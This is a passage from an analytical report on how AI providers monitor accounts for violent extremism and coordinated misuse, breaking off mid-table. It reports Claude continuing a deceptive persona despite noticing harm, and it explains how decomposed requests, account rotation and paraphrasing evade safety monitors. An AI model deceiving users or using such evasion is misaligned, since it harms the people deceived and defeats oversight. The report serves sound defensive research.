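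Police priorities also affect the record. Ellis and colleagues studied European perpetrators whom the authorities had identified before an attack. They found that 88% of interventions against religiously inspired perpetrators were intelligence-led, while 40% of the right-wing extremists came to light by chance. Police arrested one right-wing extremist for urinating on a train platform and then discovered his plot. Another injured himself while testing a device, and his wounds raised suspicion. Police will foil more plots and record more warning signs in a group they watch closely than in one they neglect.

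Undercover work also makes leakage figures harder to interpret. When a plotter reveals his plan to a supposed sympathiser who works for the FBI, a researcher may count the conversation as leakage. Rose and Morrison found a statistically significant relationship between leakage and contact with undercover agents. Such disclosures are a poor guide to what the plotter would have told people without an agent there.

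Hindsight is also a problem, because researchers who code a case usually know that the person became a terrorist, and an ambiguous remark can then look like a warning. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* describes three case studies in which researchers applied TRAP-18 to someone already known to have attacked or tried to. The researchers found between 12 and 15 of the 18 signs and concluded that the tool was fit for purpose. But a high score for a known attacker is useful only if harmless people score lower, and these case studies included no harmless people.

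Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *The Base Rate Study*, cite a review of research on violent extremism that found only six studies with a control group. They surveyed 2,108 members of the general public, recruited online, and compared the answers with data on 125 lone-actor terrorists. The terrorists more often had contact with extremism and attitudes that support crime or violence, but the public reported more of the stressful life situations that researchers sometimes treat as risk factors. No single factor predicted violent extremism. If terrorists are rare enough, even a sign that is much more common among them would pick out mostly innocent people.

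These problems affect the percentages more than the finding about methods. Dahl, Strom and Jensen all worked largely from public sources, so their agreement is not fully independent. But PST had classified data and still found that more than half of the plots it studied first came to light through police, citizens or institutions outside the intelligence services.

### From one cell to the next

In most of these cases, investigators found one cell at a time. A neighbour overheard a threat, a plotter asked an undercover agent for explosives, or police searched a home for another reason and found a bomb. Each discovery exposed one plotter and perhaps his helpers.

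Investigators have sometimes linked a first attack to other acts or plans. In the study by Strom and colleagues, one type of clue is an attack on property that led police to plans for violence by the same people. Operation Backfire also linked old fires to one another, with Ferguson's help. But such links connect several acts by one cell or network, not two cells that have never been in touch.

These records give little sign that plots were discovered through a pattern across strangers. Strom and colleagues sorted the first clues into 14 types, and none of them is a resemblance between people with no known connection. The closest is an association with a known suspect, which requires contact. The absence is some evidence that investigators rarely found plots this way, because the researchers drew up the types after collecting the cases and could have added one if needed. None of PST's six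 categories covers such a resemblance either, although 10% of its cases fall under "others".

Reports of suspicious purchases come closest to a method for finding cells that have no contact with one another. A seller can report an unusual order for chemicals without knowing the buyer's friends or ideology, so the same reporting rule can catch ten unconnected buyers. But it catches each buyer separately, without anyone having to work out that they share a cause.

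The record is weaker evidence that comparing strangers cannot work, because police have seldom had thousands of people's private questions in one place. An AI provider may have them. Garfinkel's objection to lists of downloads would still apply, because people can ask the same question for very different reasons.

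## What can an AI provider learn from one account, and what does it miss?

A self-sufficient cell that uses an AI model may ask most of its questions from one account. The provider can look for those questions with account-level monitoring, which means judging misuse from the messages and history of one account at a time.

Such cells are common in Europe as well as in the United States. According to *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026), the yearly terrorism report from the EU police agency Europol, most attacks and plots in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells that formed on their own initiative and used fairly simple methods.

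### One message, one conversation, one history

Suppose a man wants to set fire to vehicles at a car dealership. Over six weeks he asks an AI assistant to summarise news reports about an earlier fire, complains angrily about people who buy such cars, asks when a local dealer closes, and gets help wording an anonymous statement. The provider can judge each message by itself, each conversation as a whole, or the account's full history.

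A filter that judges single messages can catch an open threat or a request for something the provider never allows. The man's question about closing times would provide almost no evidence of misuse, because people who want to buy a car ask the same thing.

A whole conversation gives more context. If he asks about the dealer right after his angry complaint, the two messages look worse together than either does alone. A conversation can also show that someone keeps returning to violence, or rephrases a request after a refusal. But if he opens a new chat next week, a monitor limited to one conversation cannot connect his new question with the old complaint. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a harmless-looking message can belong to a worrying pattern, and that the pattern may run across several conversations.

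The account's history contains all four of the man's requests, along with their dates, any files he uploaded and any earlier warnings. OpenAI's human reviewers consider a flagged user's behaviour over time as well as the conversation that triggered the flag. The history can also affect the model's answers. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October that ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence.

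A longer history helps because weak evidence accumulates. As a rough illustration, suppose each of ten questions is twice as common among would-be arsonists as among other users. Asking one doubles the odds that a user is a would-be arsonist. Asking all ten would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if the questions were independent within each group. But a novelist or a student writing about the ELF might ask most of the ten in an afternoon, so the true factor is much lower. Would-be arsonists are also so rare that even with a factor of 1,024, most users who asked all ten would probably be innocent.

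### Harm that no single exchange shows

Sometimes the harmful fact lies outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio, labelled GTG-15001, that used the model Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to write messages as invented people. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people.

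The studio's standing instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic concluded that the deception, and the way the studio made money from it, were "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, however, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. In some of these, users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

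The messages were deceptive because the studio had told its customers they were talking to people. A provider can discover that only by looking at the apps' advertising or the studio's other work. Anthropic could examine some of that work because the studio had also used Claude to build the apps.

The studio used many accounts and throwaway organisations. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which Anthropic often disrupts by looking for account abuse. Independent cells would not share such infrastructure. But their requests can also be hard to judge by content, because a user can plan to do harm with the answer to an innocuously worded request.

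Another case in the same report shows what an account's history can add. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, probably on behalf of Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic found each request "individually mundane". But he also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. Because these briefings were in the same account, they revealed the purpose of supplier searches that would otherwise have looked like ordinary office work.

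He belonged to an organisation, so he had a director to brief. A person acting alone has nobody to report to and may never write down his purpose, though an investigator could learn it from a manifesto or a statement claiming responsibility if he wrote one.

Even a long account history can leave the user's purpose uncertain. In May 2026, Anthropic found that a researcher outside the United States had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu experiments. The company could describe the research plan in some detail and considered the work dangerous. But it noted that the same research could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, and it did not assert that the researcher meant harm.

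### How much does tracking a user help?

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much decomposition weakens a monitor that judges each request alone, and how much detection a provider recovers by tracking each user.

The researchers used two sets of questions on hazardous subjects. Leading models answer nearly all of the first set. They built the second from questions that safety-trained models refuse. An automated system broke questions from both sets into smaller requests, and a detector then had to identify which requests came from the refused questions.

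The researchers scored each detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta, scored only 0.60 on the divided requests, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into answering a forbidden question outright. Training it on a fifth of the test material raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. That training favoured the defender, because a real provider rarely has examples of the exact attack it will face.

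Brown and colleagues then tried to detect harmful users instead of harmful requests. They simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests each. The trained classifier scored every request, and the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious ones for each user. A second model read those together and labelled the user harmful or harmless. The system refused further requests from users labelled harmful.

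If the system kept each user's most recent requests, a heavy user would soon push older ones out of the record. Keeping the most suspicious requests avoids this and takes fairly little storage and computation, because the system stores only a short list for each user and runs the second model once more for each new request.

The benefit depended heavily on the second model. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger models being better at using the material they are given. Today's models are far more capable than Llama-3-70B and might do better.

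All the detectors raised many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history. This seriously limits their use in practice because most people use an assistant for many things. An arsonist might ask only a few relevant questions among hundreds about work, cooking and homework.

This experiment applies to independent cells more directly than most research on decomposition, because it concerns one user with one account. But its simulated users were collections of fragments from test questions. A real person's history also contains moods, grievances and plans, which might make him easier to recognise. Someone planning a simple attack, though, may ask very few of the technical questions this detector looks for.

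### Accounts do not always match people

Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to a single stable account. This is often true, but one account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anyone who read the account's history as one person's would have combined these customers' separate interests into a plan that none of them had.

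In another of Anthropic's cases, a platform accessed Claude through a service with zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the content of requests. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, and in that case Anthropic's biological classifier blocked the worrying ones. But investigators have little content to review later.

The opposite problem, one person with two accounts, occurred before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

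### Attackers who used chatbots

Jaswant Singh Chail, who was arrested at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, had discussed with a chatbot his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, later wrote that he knew of no other case in which someone appeared to have discussed planning an attack with a chatbot. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, has since listed several from 2025, including a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers, a school stabbing in Finland, and bombings in Las Vegas and Palm Springs.

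A US Army special forces soldier set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025 and died in the attack. Police disclosed within a week that he had used ChatGPT. Brown and colleagues note that he did not ask directly how to build a bomb. One of his questions was whether a consumer product was legal in Arizona. He left notes with political complaints, but the FBI reported no link to a terrorist group.

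A man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, and his use of a chatbot became public the next month. *The Dark Side of Conversational AI*, an anonymous post on My Privacy Blog that cites federal court papers, describes chatbot records and a second suspect. Prosecutors said both men held the extreme view that nobody should be brought into the world. So the attacker had an ideology, but also a contact whom police could trace by ordinary means.

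In both cases, the public learned about the chatbot use after the explosion, from investigators who already knew whose records to look for. The published record does not show whether either provider had noticed anything earlier. The German broadcaster DW notes that it is often hard to establish exactly how an attacker used AI because security agencies do not release the information.

In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, the provider had noticed the attacker months before. An 18-year-old carried out a school shooting in the Canadian town in February 2026. Later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained what the company had known in a letter to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI's automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account, and staff had reviewed it. They closed it in June 2025 for breaking the usage policy, but found no "credible and imminent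 planning" and did not tell the police.

Some employees had disagreed. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the user had described several scenarios involving gun violence, and that these employees took them as a sign of real intent and urged senior managers to alert the authorities.

After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account. O'Leary wrote that the company already had a system for recognising banned users who return, and promised to strengthen it. She did not describe an ideology or name any accomplices, so her letter does not establish whether the attacker belonged to a wider cause.

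Account-level monitoring found this attacker about eight months before the attack. The decision about whom to tell then failed, and later so did the ban. It is harder to judge how bad the decision was at the time, because OpenAI has not published how many similar accounts it closed without a referral, or how many of those users never hurt anyone.

### What a list of cases can show

HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot*, an opinion article by the former investigator Michael Varga, draws broader conclusions from cases in Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Tumbler Ridge and Pirkkala, Finland. In Pirkkala, a 16-year-old used ChatGPT in hundreds of sessions over four months before he stabbed three classmates. GNET reports that he used AI to draft a manifesto and prepare for the attack.

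Varga argues that counterterrorism agencies could have detected the use of AI in almost none of these cases, because private chats produce no signal outside the company. He gives no method for choosing the cases, and he developed a commercial product for detecting this kind of threat. All four cases are also completed attacks, so the list leaves out people whom a provider or the police stopped and makes detection look hopeless.

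The article also claims that authorities have no established legal route to the chats, but OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' chats or files between January and June 2026, as well as 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. Such requests are of limited use against an unknown cell, because the police must usually suspect someone before they can ask for that person's records.

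Other collections have a similar limitation. Small Wars Journal (2025) presents a database of plots and attacks from 2025, but includes only those in which AI played a part in the planning. The database can show what attackers asked AI for, but not what share of attackers use AI or whether those who do are easier to catch. To answer those questions, researchers would need a sample of attackers chosen without regard to AI use, and access to each attacker's chat records.

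Varga's case for studying long histories is stronger. He recommends looking for escalation across conversations instead of isolated violations. In Pirkkala, for example, a reviewer might have learned more from reading the months of sessions together than from reading each one separately. He also suggests that teams assessing a potentially violent person routinely ask which AI services the person uses, which would help with someone who has already come to their attention.

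### When providers tell the police

A provider that finds a threatening user can refuse requests, close the account or contact the police. In 2025, OpenAI published its approach to contacting the police. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, the system sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could report a user if they found an imminent threat.

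In 2026 OpenAI still required a risk to be imminent but described a looser test for imminence. O'Leary wrote that a user might pose an imminent risk without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She added that OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account to the police under the new criteria.

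She dated the work on these criteria to "several months" before her letter, so the company may have begun using them before the shooting. If so, it apparently did not apply them to accounts it had already closed. OpenAI also promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact and to review periodically how sensitive its automated detectors should be.

Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. A few days later, OpenAI published its current procedure. Automated systems flag an account, trained staff review it in context, and the more serious cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI tells only the user about most bans, including those for violence.

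OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. O'Leary put ChatGPT's users in the hundreds of millions, which works out to roughly one referral per million users at most. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing error rates or a breakdown of referrals.

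The individual cases that have become public mostly involve personal grievances. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who began telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026. His messages turned into threats to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and in May federal agents gave the county sheriff two months of his messages. An officer who read them saw repeated rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. The man pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years of probation.

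Rijo describes a similar referral from Brazil. Authorities accused a farmer of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that investigators received only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police file also lacked the replies, so in these cases the provider had a fuller view of the conversation than the police did. Replies can matter because they may show, for instance, whether a user was writing fiction or whether the model encouraged him.

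Anthropic has also reported users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who now faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts this as one of two referrals within six weeks. The other was over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive. Brinsa criticises Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for either referral.

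These users talked about violence beforehand with a chatbot, as many earlier attackers did with friends and relatives. Their cases show that some people confide in an assistant, but not how many, because a provider's referrals include only those who did. They also show how much the procedure depends on such talk. The man at the car dealership never told the assistant what he meant to do. Reviewers might find his history odd, but even OpenAI's looser criteria would give them little reason to call the police.

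OpenAI and Anthropic made these referrals voluntarily. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, argues for a law that would require providers to report clear threats. It acknowledges that such a law might not have resolved the Tumbler Ridge case, where the danger was not clearly imminent, so it proposes that an independent body of experts decide borderline cases instead of a company with its own interests at stake. But the experts would still depend on the provider to send them cases, so they could not help with a cell whose account had never attracted attention.

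## How do providers link accounts, and which links are missing between independent cells?

A provider can also search for accounts that belong to the same operator. Most public information about how AI companies do this comes from Anthropic.

### What gives an operator away

Anthropic's most detailed reports concern distillation, which means training an AI model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

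In the DeepSeek case, the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which software spreads work over many accounts. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and request metadata, the technical information sent with each request. It used the metadata to trace the activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and in the Moonshot case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

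The content of the requests was further evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business user might write one such prompt, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

These signals exist because an operator has to pay for accounts, run them from somewhere and give them work, and it is easier to reuse a card, server or prompt than to find a new one each time. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown et al., 2025) adds that creating accounts and rotating between them may itself produce anomalies that a provider can detect.

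However, a link between accounts is weak evidence of what their owner intends. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) cites an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies. Many of those customers presumably wanted extra free use.

### Alibaba and Moonshot

The largest campaign in Anthropic's September 2026 report produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic attributes it to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 per account. Each request included a fixed prompt, inserted by the operators' software, that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then used the transcripts to train its Qwen models. A provider that notices a prompt like this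 in one account can search for the same words in all the others.

The operators had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Such a move is evidence that the accounts are linked, because if thousands of them take up the same work just after a ban, somebody has probably redirected it. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, since the proxy services that resell access to Claude often have several customers.

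Anthropic had earlier given US senators a different count for Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports nearly 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. The two counts cover different periods, so they should not be combined.

The Moonshot accounts would have been much harder to notice one at a time. According to Anthropic, over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. It used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, so the average account sent about 56 requests, or fewer than six a day, which is less than many ordinary users send. The requests came from real customers who wanted different things, but the same network carried them all. Independent cells lack that shared network, although they have a common purpose.

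Bans often fail to stop an operator for long. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the same platform using subscriptions under new identities. An investigator who knows the project can watch for it to reappear.

The attributions to Chinese companies are in dispute. CyberScoop describes an advisory in which three US agencies, including the FBI, made similar allegations about requests routed across different accounts and platforms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common industry practice. Anthropic has not published the account records, so outsiders cannot use them to settle the dispute.

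### The espionage campaign

The most serious case of decomposition that Anthropic has described also came from a single organisation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) covers a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 companies and government agencies. The group's software split each intrusion into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It tracked the attack's progress and used the combined results from many sessions to choose the next task.

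The software thus did the assembly work, which independent cells have nobody to do. It also performed several operations per second at peak, and Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It does not say which signals connected those accounts, so we cannot conclude from this case that comparing their content would have been enough to link them.

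A later analysis suggests that the variety of the group's requests would not have stood out. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They combined each user's activity in the chat application, the coding tool and the programming interface, matched it to a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave each user a risk score. The espionage group received the maximum score of 100 and had used 30 techniques. The median was 16, but several low-risk users exceeded 30. The group stood out because it used AI to chain the steps together. Separate cells would not leave that trace, because no software passes one cell's results to the next.

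### Links that strangers lack

If ten people in ten cities used the same assistant for the same violent cause, a search for shared payment or device data would find no links between them. Friends who plan together, like the members of The Family, might occasionally share a card or an internet connection, but ordinary housemates do too, so sharing one doesn't show that people are planning together.

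If the provider closes one cell's account, nobody moves that cell's work to the other nine. The banned person might return under a second account, but linking the two accounts would lead only to the same person.

Shared infrastructure sometimes links people who have nothing to do with each other. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) explains that researchers and students turn to unofficial resellers because AI companies restrict access from some countries and charge more than individuals may be able to afford. Anthropic found that logins to the reseller account with more than a dozen unrelated customers came through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. Two independent cells that bought from the same reseller could therefore appear connected to each other, and to a student who was using it to write a thesis.

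Independent cells also lack a shared schedule, though they may react to the same news. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A shift that large, all for one purpose, suggests a single decision, even though ordinary users try new models too. An attack reported on television might prompt several cells to ask about it that week, along with a much larger number of curious or frightened people.

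*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) shows how strongly one event can synchronise people without a coordinator. The researchers collected more than a million messages from 195 public Telegram channels during the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. On 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the channels published 10,201 messages about the conflict, about ten times the daily median for that summer. The researchers could not rule out that some channels were coordinated, but the war explains the surge well enough without coordination.

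A cell that acts only once also lacks the link of repeated participation. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows why this link matters, using product ratings. The method first measures how far a product's ratings depart from the usual pattern, without looking at who gave them. It then scores each account by adding up the departures in which it took part. An account that joins in *r* manipulated ratings therefore gains, on average, *r* times as much evidence as one that joins in once.

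The researchers inserted manipulated ratings into historical Amazon data and varied how often they reused the same accounts, without changing the ratings themselves. As reuse increased, the AUC for identifying the manipulating accounts rose from 0.50 (chance) to about 0.80. The ratings were distorted in every case, but the method could not identify the accounts responsible unless they were reused.

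Guo and colleagues exclude one-off attackers from the method's scope for this reason. An AI provider might likewise notice a surge of questions about some subject and be unable to tell which users belonged to a campaign. Ten cells among hundreds of millions of users would probably not even cause a visible surge.

### The same texts and the same targets

The remaining links between cells come from their shared cause. Cells read the same public material, and some may paste passages from a manifesto into an assistant or use a prompt that sympathisers have posted online. A provider could search for those words, as it could for Alibaba's fixed prompt, and connect the accounts of strangers who share no payment card or device.

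It would also find journalists and students, the problem Garfinkel saw in lists of downloads. Alibaba's prompt was a better link because it served a specialised purpose and the same software inserted it each time.

Cells that write in their own words are harder to match. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested this by adding campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels, with posts written by a language model, to the real Telegram messages. Each campaign had a single operator, but the detectors used only public posts, so the results on wording may apply to people with no connection to each other better than any finding about payment cards.

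A detector for identical text found copied posts perfectly but did no better than chance when each channel put the message in its own words, as independent people normally would. A second detector compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. It separated the campaign channels from the rest almost perfectly when each campaign channel posted the message four times a day among ten ordinary posts.

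The detector did much worse with a quieter campaign, in which each channel posted a vague message once a day in its own style. The AUC was still 0.87, but on average only 3% of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign, so an analyst who checked those ten would usually find none. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. These false positives were unevenly spread across political groups, and most were channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same state outlets.

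A cell that asks three or four relevant questions among several hundred would produce an even weaker signal. Its questions also need not repeat a message, because someone asking for a dealer's opening hours is not trying to persuade anybody. On this evidence, shared meaning is a weak link between cells unless they often talk about the cause.

Another experiment by the researchers comes closer to independent cells. They built a simulated Telegram in which AI agents ran the ordinary channels, and let some of these agents see a campaign's posts. In each of two runs, 15 ordinary channels then published the campaign's message in their own words without being told to. The embedding detector wrongly flagged 11 of those 15 as campaign members, along with about half of the other 105 ordinary channels.

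The difference is suggestive, but the detector barely worked in the simulation because channels written by AI resembled one another far more than real ones do. Antonakaki and Ioannidis treated the converted channels as false alarms. A provider looking for independent cells might want to find people who had adopted an idea in this way, but only those who meant to act on it violently. Similar wording does not distinguish them from the others.

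Shared targets raise the same difficulty. Ten cells might ask about one company, but so might its customers, employees and peaceful critics. Anthropic has nevertheless grouped users partly by what they were trying to do. Its September report describes several sets of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. The affiliates appeared to work separately with their own tools, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to the same operation.

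This is the closest published example of linking separate people by content. It differs from the case of independent cells because Anthropic already had evidence that the users were breaking into computer systems, and ShinyHunters was a known group. Similar methods also don't establish that users belong to the same group, since criminals can copy methods from public reports without ever being in contact.

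### What an identity check can do

An operator's main advantage is that he can pose as many people, and an identity check makes that harder. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check in which an individual shows a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic uses the check only in a few situations. It can require one when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

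If Anthropic had required this check for all 5,380 accounts in the Moonshot network, the operator would have needed thousands of acceptable documents and matching faces. Some operators may find real people to pass the check for them, but the cost grows with every account.

The ten strangers would all pass the identity check, since each has a genuine document and a matching face. The check would only confirm that they are ten different people. They might not have to take it, because they are neither reselling access nor connecting from an unsupported country. A verified name also doesn't guarantee that its owner is sending the requests. For example, one of the ShinyHunters attackers worked for about three weeks with a stolen API key, the code that a customer's software uses to identify itself to the provider.

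Identity checks could still help with each cell separately. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* suggests stronger identity or payment verification to make tracking a user's history more effective. A person who cannot easily open a second account leaves a longer record in the first, and a provider that bans him is more likely to recognise him if he returns. The provider can also give the police a name if it refers him to them.

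## Can a monitor that compares accounts find what no single account shows?

Ten strangers who share no payment card, device or schedule may still ask an assistant similar questions. A provider can look for that similarity through cross-account monitoring, which means judging misuse by comparing or combining the activity of many accounts. It can sort a batch of past conversations, or compare each new request with earlier ones before the model answers.

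### Clio

The best-documented batch system is Clio, which Anthropic runs on conversations with Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built it to learn how people use the model without having staff read millions of private conversations.

Clio first uses a language model to summarise each conversation, for example by stating the task the user requested, while leaving out private details. It turns each summary into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard algorithm that places a number of centre points and assigns each item to the nearest one. A language model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and description. Finally, Clio arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time,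 compared with 5% for random guessing.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards any group that comes from too few accounts, so it would miss a handful of independent cells. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns that filter off, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts. This makes the system more useful against misuse but also more open to privacy objections.

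Clio has found misuse that no single conversation showed. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were engaged in coordinated abuse and removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play. Clio also led staff to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some resellers varied their text enough to escape a search for matching words, but Clio grouped their conversations by meaning.

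In the first two cases, staff used the group to decide which accounts to examine, then found evidence of coordination in those accounts. The same follow-up on independent cells would find real people who had never been in contact. The keyword accounts broke a rule against coordinated abuse, which strangers acting separately would not break.

Anthropic's work before the 2024 US elections may come closer. It selected conversations about American politics and voting, used Clio to group them, and had staff review the groups. Most of the election-related activity it removed involved ordinary campaigning tasks, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited. Tamkin and colleagues do not say whether those users were connected, and supporters of one candidate could write such material separately. But each user broke the rules individually, so a monitor that checks one account at a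 time could in principle have found them too.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish what a user intends. They also say it is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically based only on a Clio group, partly to avoid punishing innocent users.

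Researchers now use Clio mainly to study ordinary behaviour on a large scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) applied Clio's privacy framework to about 1.5 million interactions from one week in December 2025, looking for signs that AI use was disempowering people. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an academic project with Anthropic, used Clio to study how people worked with Claude in 249,834 conversations. For safety work, Anthropic uses Clio for a broad view across users, together with a system called hierarchical summarization, which examines an individual user's interactions in depth and flags potential harm.

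### Comparing requests as they arrive

A batch analysis may reveal a campaign only after the damage is done. In May 2026, Davis Brown and a partly new team published a faster approach, a monitor that compares requests from different accounts while an attack is still under way. Brown's 2025 experiment had tracked simulated users one at a time. The new monitor is meant for attacks in which software divides a hacking task among several AI agents, so that each agent's record looks like ordinary technical work.

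The monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. It gives the request a score for how suspicious it looks in its own context.
2. It converts the request into an embedding and finds the clusters of earlier requests closest to it.
3. It keeps a short list of the most suspicious entries in each cluster and drops duplicates.
4. If the new request or the evidence in its cluster passes a threshold, a second language model reads the listed entries together and decides whether to allow or deny the request.

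The second step saves a great deal of computation because the monitor compares each new request only with the centre of each cluster, not with every earlier request. The computation needed for this step grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

The researchers used a two-month test with hired or volunteer attackers mainly to improve the monitor's design, although such a test would normally be pass or fail. Related requests had sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, so the researchers let the monitor draw on several nearby clusters at once. Ambiguous requests had also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and ranks the remaining entries by how suspicious they are.

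### How moderate scores add up

Suppose a single request goes to the second model if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1. A cluster keeps its four highest scores and also goes to the second model once they add up to at least 1.8. These numbers and the rule of adding scores are invented for illustration. Five accounts now send requests that land in the same cluster.

| Request from | Score | Scores the cluster keeps | Total |
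|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Account B | 0.40 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Account C | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Account D | 0.50 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 | 1.45 |
| Account E | 0.55 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 1.90 |

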